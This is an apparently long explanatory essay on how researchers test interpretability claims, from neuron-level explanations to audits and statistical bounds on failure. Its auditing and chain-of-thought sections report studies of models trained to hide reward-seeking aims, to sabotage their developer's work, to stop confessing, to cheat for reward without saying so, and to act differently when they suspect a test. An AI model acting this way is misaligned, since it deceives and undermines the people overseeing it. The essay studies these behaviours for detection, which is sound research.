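Cammarata now rejects a view that he helped to create. In 2019, he and a colleague found the original example of superposition, in which a feature for cars in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could retrieve it. He now reports that no later neuron retrieves it, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind. His new explanation for the neuron for cats and cars is that it responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's report.

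Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he added later improvements in network design, keeping the network's size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of them were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the superposition account is right, neurons in a smaller network should mix unrelated things together. In his small networks, neurons instead covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than one kind of car. These results concern image models, so they don't settle what happens in a language model.

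He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which the range of things a neuron detects grows step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected unrelated things.

Researchers had found far fewer interpretable neurons in language models in 2023. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI put the share at about 1.7%, by its most generous measure. In a small model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

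For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The models, the tools and the definition of success all differ from those behind the 1.7% figure, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure how much the field has improved.

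Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. He says the percentage depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations people count. For example, one neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and his associates. It has one function if only the strong activations count, and several related functions if the weak ones do too. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations. He says people should treat any such score as a rough indication.

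The tools used to study a neuron can also make it look polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated functions. Cammarata's software showed a neuron for the *Titanic* as having unrelated functions too, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The software had looked only at the preceding text. This is a fair reason to distrust reports of polysemanticity. But a determined researcher can find something in common between almost any two subjects, so a description that fits all of a neuron's activations is weak evidence of a single function until someone uses it to make predictions.

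Goodfire also has a commercial interest in how much of a model's internals has been explained. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about acquiring it or forming a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

### Goodfire's tests of its descriptions

In November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them.

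The team first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. It kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The team calls this effect modest and concludes that researchers can concentrate on a neuron's strong activations.

A small percentage can still mean a large loss of ability. In a discussion of sparse autoencoders, Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) recommends converting any rise in loss into the equivalent reduction in training computation. At the time, inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders into a model usually reduced the model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

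The refitted Chinchilla formula can roughly convert the 2.9% rise in loss into a loss of training computation. The formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla, of which only about 0.157 is reducible. A 2.9% rise adds 0.057, which corresponds to training with about a sixth of the computation. Qwen's loss follows its own curve, so the true figure may be quite different. But the calculation suggests that the weak activations, taken together, may contribute a good deal to the model's performance.

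Next, the team sorted each neuron's activations into modes, according to which earlier neurons caused them and how later neurons used them. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

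- A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. This repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that the method could have repaired.
- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

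These tests improve on judging descriptions by whether they sound plausible, because each test could have failed. The first is the easiest, since random text is unlikely to be about Colorado or anything similar. Even a judge with 95% accuracy can be wrong about most of the passages it flags. Suppose one passage in 1,000 activates a neuron, and the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate it and 95% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also wrongly flag 4,995 others.

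The simulation test is more demanding because it measures the effect on the model. It also shows how much a description leaves out. Even when the test was limited to strong activations, 27% of the repairable damage remained.

### Tests and objections from other researchers

Some support for using neurons as units of analysis came from outside Goodfire. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that a circuit made of neurons can be as sparse as one made of sparse autoencoder features. Researchers had often assumed that they would need far more neurons than features to account for the same behaviour.

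*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron appears polysemantic from the prompts alone, but it has one effect on the output. An automated description based on what activates the neuron did not mention "John".

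Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's view but is a narrower finding, because a neuron could contribute one concept at a time and still serve different purposes in different texts. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Information can therefore be readable even when it is spread across many neurons.

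*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% came from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the experiment on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed for each token. In all four families of ordinary models, which have no separate experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed went up:

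| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For someone trying to explain a model's output, the number of neurons matters more than the share. A person who spent one minute on each of Gemma's 286,000 neurons would need about 4,800 hours, or more than two working years, to examine them all for a single token.

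The group also found that the 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model was favourable because Tigges and colleagues had left untouched the expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their method keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The router may make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only legal texts to one expert, the neurons there will appear to specialise in law even if they would respond to other texts too. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by a simple statistical method instead of the router's choices, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens into groups. The group has not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends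 less on the token itself.

Another objection concerns the texts used to test descriptions of a model's internals. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that people want interpretability mainly for situations nobody has foreseen, so researchers should test their descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does, which is a useful baseline. For example, someone who sees the word "Colorado" in a prompt can guess that the answer may involve Colorado without examining any neurons.

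Neurons may also be the wrong units in some networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* examined AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. It found that explanations based on principal components (the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in activations) were more complete and easier to understand than explanations based on neurons. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet's design is even older than InceptionV1's, but the result is still a reason not to assume that neurons are the best units in every network.

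Hilton objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and thinks it leaves the basic problems as hard as they were. That criticism predates the companion paper, whose measurements address part of it. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture. His team at Google DeepMind had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far.

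### What a score of 100% would mean

A reader can compare these estimates by asking what would be true if each of them reached 100%.

| Estimate | What it counts | What 100% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.01% (Hilton) | The inner workings of the best models | Researchers could explain everything the model computes |
| About 25% (Lindsey and colleagues) | Prompts on which attribution graphs gave satisfying insight | Researchers would learn something useful about every prompt they tried |
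| 73% (Tigges and colleagues) | Repairable damage that a simulated neuron repairs | Descriptions would capture all the repairable effects of strong activations |
| About 90% (Cammarata) | Neuron poles with one main job | Every pole would have one main job |

Hilton's figure must be a judgement rather than a measurement, since ARC has no method for scoring a frontier model. It would be hard to justify choosing 0.01% over 0.1%. His main point does not depend on the exact number, because a group that cannot fully explain a model with 432 parameters has good reason to doubt that anyone can explain one with hundreds of billions.

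Cammarata's figure comes from inspecting an actual model, but even a perfect score would mean only that people had a reliable list of the model's parts, not that they understood the model.

### Why a list of jobs does not explain a long computation

Such a list leaves out how the network combines its neurons' outputs, as the nine-parameter network described earlier shows. Its neuron Answer adds Sum to −2 times Both, so the network detects whether exactly one input is on. If someone changed the −2 to −1, the network would detect whether at least one input is on. The descriptions of Sum and Both would still be just as accurate, but the network would give a different answer when both inputs are on.

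An explanation therefore has to include how the neurons combine. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token could form about 41 billion pairs. The neurons in most pairs probably have little effect on each other, but researchers have to find the exceptions. Descriptions of neurons also leave out attention, which moves information between tokens. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Tigges and colleagues have begun to study these combinations by tracing two circuits that determine which of a neuron's meanings applies.

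Small errors also build up over a long computation. If descriptions predict each step correctly 97% of the time and their errors are independent, they will predict 50 steps in a row correctly only about 22% of the time. ARC ran into a version of this problem in its 432-parameter network, where the errors in its approximate descriptions mattered more as it moved on to more complex neurons. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

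In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. If 30 words take three hours, a chain of thought with 3,000 words would take 300 hours, and more if the connections between distant parts of the text are important. Anthropic suggested that AI might help make sense of the circuits, and Goodfire already uses agents to describe neurons. People would then have to check the agents' explanations, which is difficult when the explanations are too long for anyone to read.

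As part of its longer-term plan, ARC is looking for algorithms that calculate quantities such as the probability of a very rare failure directly from a model's parameters, since sampling would be unlikely to catch such a failure. Such an algorithm might let a developer bound how often a model fails without giving anyone an explanation they could follow. ARC calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic, but says it may not be interpretability.

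## Testing whether an explanation is true and useful

An explanation of a model's internals can sound convincing and still be wrong. An assessor can start with easy checks that rule out illusions, then use harder ones that measure whether the explanation is useful.

### Running the method on a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. If each of 10,000 places has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for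 networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found this problem with sparse autoencoders. The researchers made copies of Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the copies' trained parameters with random numbers of a similar size. They trained autoencoders on both versions and had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, a language model read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the feature had been active there.

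The score was the AUC, the probability that the judge ranks a random correct example above a random incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Descriptions of the random network scored about as well as those of the trained one for the largest Pythia model, but worse for the smallest models.

The random networks scored well partly because a token such as "cat" starts with the same vector each time it appears, so an autoencoder can easily find a feature for "cat" even if the network does nothing useful with it. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector at each appearance, the score fell to about chance. They also found that features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens than those in earlier layers in the trained models, but not in the random networks. The autoencoders may therefore find learned features in trained models,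 even though the usual average score doesn't show it. Such scores, including the 95% for Goodfire's descriptions of neurons, are hard to interpret without a random network's score for comparison.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this question into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to B random versions of the network and counts how many, k, score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce such a result, is

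p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 of them do, p is 31/101, or about 0.31, and the result is no evidence that the method has found anything the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Words such as "awful" probably produce distinctive activations even in a random network, so the probe can learn to recognise them by itself. The test can also confirm a finding, as it did when probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Much of this information was already in the vectors for the place names, but probes on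 the last layers of the trained model still did significantly better than probes on random layers.

Passing is a low bar, however, because two incompatible explanations can both do far better than chance. Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, which both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that the output is still right and concludes that A does the work. Another who switches off A concludes that B does. Setting one neuron to the wrong value reveals the difference:

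| | Input 1, nothing changed | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted if only A matters | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted if only B matters | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted if either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Real networks have many such backup routes. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, since A alone and B alone are equally simple. If researchers cannot distinguish between the candidate explanations with further interventions, they should report all of them.

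Some researchers believe that a network implements one true algorithm and that their job is to find it. They can accept all of this because they also need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from others.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

An explanation should also let people predict what the model will do with inputs that nobody used to develop the explanation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. A model could get every training example right with either of two rules, because the training data contained no strings that were valid under only one of them. Under the first rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the second, the brackets also have to nest properly. The string "())(" is valid under only the first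 rule, because its third bracket has no opening bracket to match.

The researchers looked at the models' attention on familiar strings. In some models, part of the attention mechanism distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, so the researchers could predict the models' behaviour from their internals.

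They then disabled the attention patterns by making each model attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with one version of the pattern became worse at the nesting rule, as expected, but models with another version became better at it. That second version had been a reliable sign of the nesting rule even though it made models worse at it. Similarly, red hair can help to predict how someone responds to a painkiller even though hair colour has no effect on pain.

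Disabling attention lowered the models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it could change their behaviour on new strings a great deal. A researcher who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the attention patterns didn't matter.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether individual answers from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would be correct. One task asked whether an item's price fell between two limits. Earlier research had identified where the model represents the results of comparing the price with each limit. For each new prompt, the researchers copied these internal values into the model's processing of other prompts that it was known to answer correctly. If the model then gave the expected answers, they predicted that its answer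 to the new prompt was correct.

They compared this method with the model's own confidence and with an ordinary probe, first on prompts like those used to develop the methods and then on prompts with a different currency format. The scores are AUCs:

| Method | Familiar prompts | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
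| Copying the internal values | 0.91 | 0.86 |

A test using only familiar prompts would have favored the probe. Across five tasks, copying the values did best under eight of ten kinds of change. It had no clear advantage on familiar exam questions from MMLU, probably because those questions cover many subjects and share little except their multiple-choice format. Copying the values also depends on knowing how the model does the task, which researchers know for few of the tasks that matter to customers.

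Li and colleagues found that a pattern can predict a model's behaviour without causing it, whereas Huang and colleagues found that causes predict behaviour best. The results are compatible because the two groups were predicting different things. Li's group predicted which rule a model followed. To learn which patterns go with which rule, it needed many trained models whose behaviour it could check, and a frontier developer has only a few. Huang's group predicted where a single model would fail, which is closer to the developer's problem.

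The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) is a competition that extends this kind of test to difficult mathematics. Entrants receive an olympiad problem that a model has solved and predict whether the model will still succeed after changes to the problem, such as different side lengths for a triangle. Guessing would be right half the time. In the organisers' first trials on a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe reached 58% and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69%. Both figures are uncertain by seven to ten points, so it isn't clear that the second method is better. The results suggest that a simple reading of a model's internals reveals little about whether its solution rests on sound reasoning.

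### Finding a planted behaviour

Nobody has a list of an unmodified frontier model's hidden faults to check an explanation against. Researchers get around this by planting a fault in a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would overrate, and to keep this aim secret. For example, the graders supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without being told its aim. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

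The winners used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw revealing answers from the model. Since every winning team had the training data as well as the parameters, the result doesn't show that looking inside the model was necessary. Four teams is also a small sample, and nobody can repeat the game once they know the answer.

AI agents can replay the game many times because each new copy starts without knowing the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for chat, data analysis and interpretability found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Much of that gain could come from the extra attempts, since four independent tries with a 13% chance each would succeed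 at least once 43% of the time. The researchers had also developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on another.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a short version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to examine the results, and classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models.

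The agent's own reports and scores identified only one saboteur. It had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, which is about what a harmless model would score. The researcher succeeded because he read the worst conversations himself.

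Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and the models also sabotaged some work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch. The audit's success is therefore good evidence that it would detect open sabotage of this kind, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

The method of planting a fault also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. Investigators found the behaviour much more often in models trained on documents. Faults that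 arise in ordinary training may resemble neither kind of planted fault, so an auditor's success rate on planted faults may not apply to them.

### Beating simpler methods

A true explanation may be less useful than a simpler tool. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. Linear probes did better, especially on unfamiliar prompts, and the team reduced its work on autoencoders. Autoencoders may still be useful for discovering things that nobody has thought to label.

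*AuditBench* compared a wider range of tools on the harder task of finding an unknown behaviour. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agent could always chat with the target, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
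| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without it, the same three tools did no better than chat alone, so most of the gain came from trying more varied prompts. Tools that used the model's internals helped with some of the easier targets, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of target.

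Anthropic had reported that interpretability tools were important to winning the earlier game. Sheshadri and colleagues' result is better evidence about auditing in general because it covers 56 targets instead of one. However, it measures how well a small model uses each tool. The researchers found that some tools produced accurate clues that this model ignored or misread, so the tools might rank differently with a better investigator.

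A simple method can also achieve a lot without a full explanation. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) examined why a web agent tries to use buttons and search boxes that don't exist. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, a list of the possible actions on each live web page. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't there instead of clicking the "Shop" link.

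A probe predicted these inventions with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. The researchers then used a probe's direction to alter the activations, which corrected up to 85% of the inventions but turned 7% of the valid actions into inventions. At those rates, inventions would fall from 326 to about 96 per 1,000 actions.

Finding the cause was much harder. Aghzal and colleagues could not trace the mistakes to a small set of components, and the best combination of component changes corrected only 8.9% of them. The sparse autoencoder features that best separated invented actions from valid ones had no clear connection to the problem. The agent also relied on different information in different cases. When the researchers scrambled the list, the agent could still recover its choice from its own earlier actions in about half of the valid steps.

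The correction lost much of its effect when the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in a data format called JSON. The probe's direction apparently reflected something about the format as well as the tendency to invent actions. An even simpler baseline would be an ordinary program that checks whether the chosen action is on the list and, if it isn't, asks the agent to choose again. This could detect every case, because an invented action is by definition not on the list.

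### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Results like these have divided researchers over what interpretability should aim for. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued for a "pragmatic" programme in which researchers choose a measurable task connected to a safety problem, try the simplest methods first and judge each method by whether it helps. One of the team's examples came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of runs in a safety test. This was suspicious because the model often recognised tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%, so they learned something important about the test without explaining most of what the model was doing.

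The main weakness of this programme is that progress on the chosen task may stop reflecting progress on the real problem. Nanda's team recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own tasks, but it is not obvious how they would notice the flaws in time. Practical tasks also still need controls. For example, if subtracting a random direction from Sonnet's activations had raised the rate just as much, we could learn little about recognising tests from the 8%.

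Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied that researchers should keep pursuing the ambitious goal of fully understanding how networks work. He argued that two explanations of a model's motives may predict the same visible behaviour, so researchers may have to understand the mechanism to tell them apart. He added that future models may differ greatly from today's, and that a deep understanding is more likely to carry over to them than methods that happen to work now.

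The web agent's sensitivity to formatting supports Gao's second point on a small scale. The correction worked well until a detail changed, and nobody understood the mechanism well enough to predict which details would matter. But the argument for ambitious research is mainly about later models, because the research does not yet give developers an alternative to pragmatic methods. ARC's researchers still cannot fully explain a network with 432 parameters, so a developer releasing a model next month has to rely on those methods and test them under as many conditions as possible.

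### Checking the model's own account

Reading a model's chain of thought is the simplest method, and researchers can test how much it reveals. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, and an honest chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

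The group also trained models in settings where they could earn rewards by cheating. The models learned to cheat almost every time, but in most settings their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. Højmark and colleagues found a smaller gap in o3 between how often the model acted to please a grader and how often it mentioned one, though the two experiments are not directly comparable.

A model's account of itself can be wrong without any intention to deceive, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added numbers by the method taught in schools but had used a different one. Training can also make a model less forthcoming. The *AuditBench* models often admitted their hidden behaviour when the researchers first asked. The researchers then had a language model rewrite these answers to remove the admissions and trained the models on the new versions. Afterwards the models confessed far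 less often but still had the behaviour. A developer who trains a model to stop saying alarming things may therefore remove evidence of a problem without fixing it.

Without such training, a model's reasoning can reveal a lot. When one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs was asked to release another model without permission, it wrote that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic", then raised the possibility that the request was a test.

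Several researchers have replied to Chen's group that its hints were too easy. A model can copy a professor's answer without including that step in its written reasoning. In August 2025, METR repeated this kind of experiment with hints that took a lot of work to use. The models almost always left clear evidence of the hint in their reasoning, because they had to work it out in writing. A Google DeepMind group similarly found that when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning, models had trouble hiding that reasoning from a monitor unless they had substantial help.

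An assessor can check whether a model needs written reasoning for a task by preventing it from writing any. If the model succeeds 90% of the time with written reasoning and 88% without, the text may have little to do with how it reaches its answers. If its success rate falls from 90% to 20%, most of its successes depend on the text. Even then, the text may show how the model did the task but leave out why it chose one approach over another. The assessor also has to repeat the check for each new model, because a better model may be able to do the same task without written reasoning.

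## Checking promises about how a model will behave

Customers and regulators mostly want to know what a model will not do. A developer can support such a promise with a proof, statistics, or an argument that draws on many kinds of evidence. The table is ordered from the strongest assurance to the weakest.

| Assurance | What it can establish | Do frontier models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A failure cannot happen on any input within stated limits | No, though some of the software around them could |
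| Statistical bound | The failure rate on requests like the test questions is below some figure | Yes, for failures that are easy to test and recognise |
| Forecast of rare failures | Roughly how likely a failure is that never appeared in the tests | Only in experiments, mostly on models from 2024 |
| Argument | The risk is probably small, if the premises hold | Yes, for example in Anthropic's risk reports |

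### Proofs about ordinary software

In formal verification, people specify exactly what a program must never do, then write a mathematical proof that it never does it. A short program called a proof checker checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can write such proofs despite making mistakes, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again.

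Formally verifying software used to take experts years. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

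The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The proofs cover 239 of its test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they rule out any crash, memory error or failed internal check on inputs under 64 MB. Testing could never establish this, because there are about 1.2 × 10^24 possible inputs of only ten bytes, and the proofs cover inputs millions of times longer.

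The guarantee holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it does not cover a faulty chip. A program that meets the guarantee can also still give wrong answers, because the proofs are only about crashes and similar errors.

### Why nobody can do the same for a frontier model

People can prove how very small networks will behave. A few lines of algebra show that the ten-parameter network ARC built by hand always picks the larger of two numbers. The nine-parameter network from the textbook shows why such proofs become difficult. Suppose its two inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and someone wants to prove that Answer never goes above 1.

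A quick method works out the range of each neuron separately. Sum must lie between 0 and 2, and Both between 0 and 1. Answer is Sum minus twice Both, so it must lie between −2 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to be useful, because it allows for Sum to be 2 while Both is 0, which can never happen.

An exact method checks each possibility separately. If Both is off, the inputs add up to no more than 1, and Answer equals their sum. If Both is on, the inputs add up to more than 1, and Answer equals 2 minus their sum. So Answer is never above 1.

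One neuron that can be on or off gave two cases to check, and each further neuron can double the number. ARC's 432-parameter network has 160 on-or-off states, which gives up to 2^160 cases, or about 1.5 × 10^48. Many of these are impossible, but the exact method would still have to rule them out. The quick method avoids this growth in cases, but its ranges tend to widen with every layer. A large language model may use hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token, so the exact method would take far too long and the quick one would probably give ranges too wide to be useful.

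Even with unlimited computing power, a developer would have to decide what to prove. Helping with a cyberattack, unlike crashing, has no exact definition, because the same description of a security flaw can help someone fix it or exploit it. A developer could train a second network to label answers as harmful and try to prove that the first never produces an answer the second would flag. That guarantee would only be as reliable as the second network's labels.

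Proofs are more promising for the software around a model. If an agent works in a closed environment, a developer might prove that the program controlling the boundary never lets a message out, whatever the agent writes. This would work even if nobody understood the agent. But it would prevent only harms that require crossing the boundary, and developers would still have to set the boundary up correctly, which they failed to do in several of the agent incidents of 2026.

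### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Without a proof, a developer can run the model many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability p on each request, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is then (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound, we find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. The last column below applies the rule to a service that gives a billion answers a day.

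| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Ten thousand tests without a failure cannot rule out 300,000 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower, or even zero. A developer might accept 300,000 badly formatted tables a day, but not that many sets of instructions for making a weapon.

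It is also easy to set the bound too low. If the automated judge detects only 80% of failures, 10,000 tests without a detected failure give a bound of 3.75 in 10,000. If the 10,000 tests are 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the rewording makes no difference to the answer, the developer has in effect run 100 tests and the bound is 3 in 100. And if a developer runs 10,000 tests for each of 20 kinds of failure, and each kind happens 3 times in 10,000, on average one kind will not appear in its tests at all.

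### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the tests

A count of failures doesn't distinguish a request that nearly produced a dangerous answer from one that never could. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring a request's "elicitation probability", or how often it would produce the unwanted behaviour if someone sent it repeatedly. Many requests that a model nearly always refuses have a small chance of producing that behaviour.

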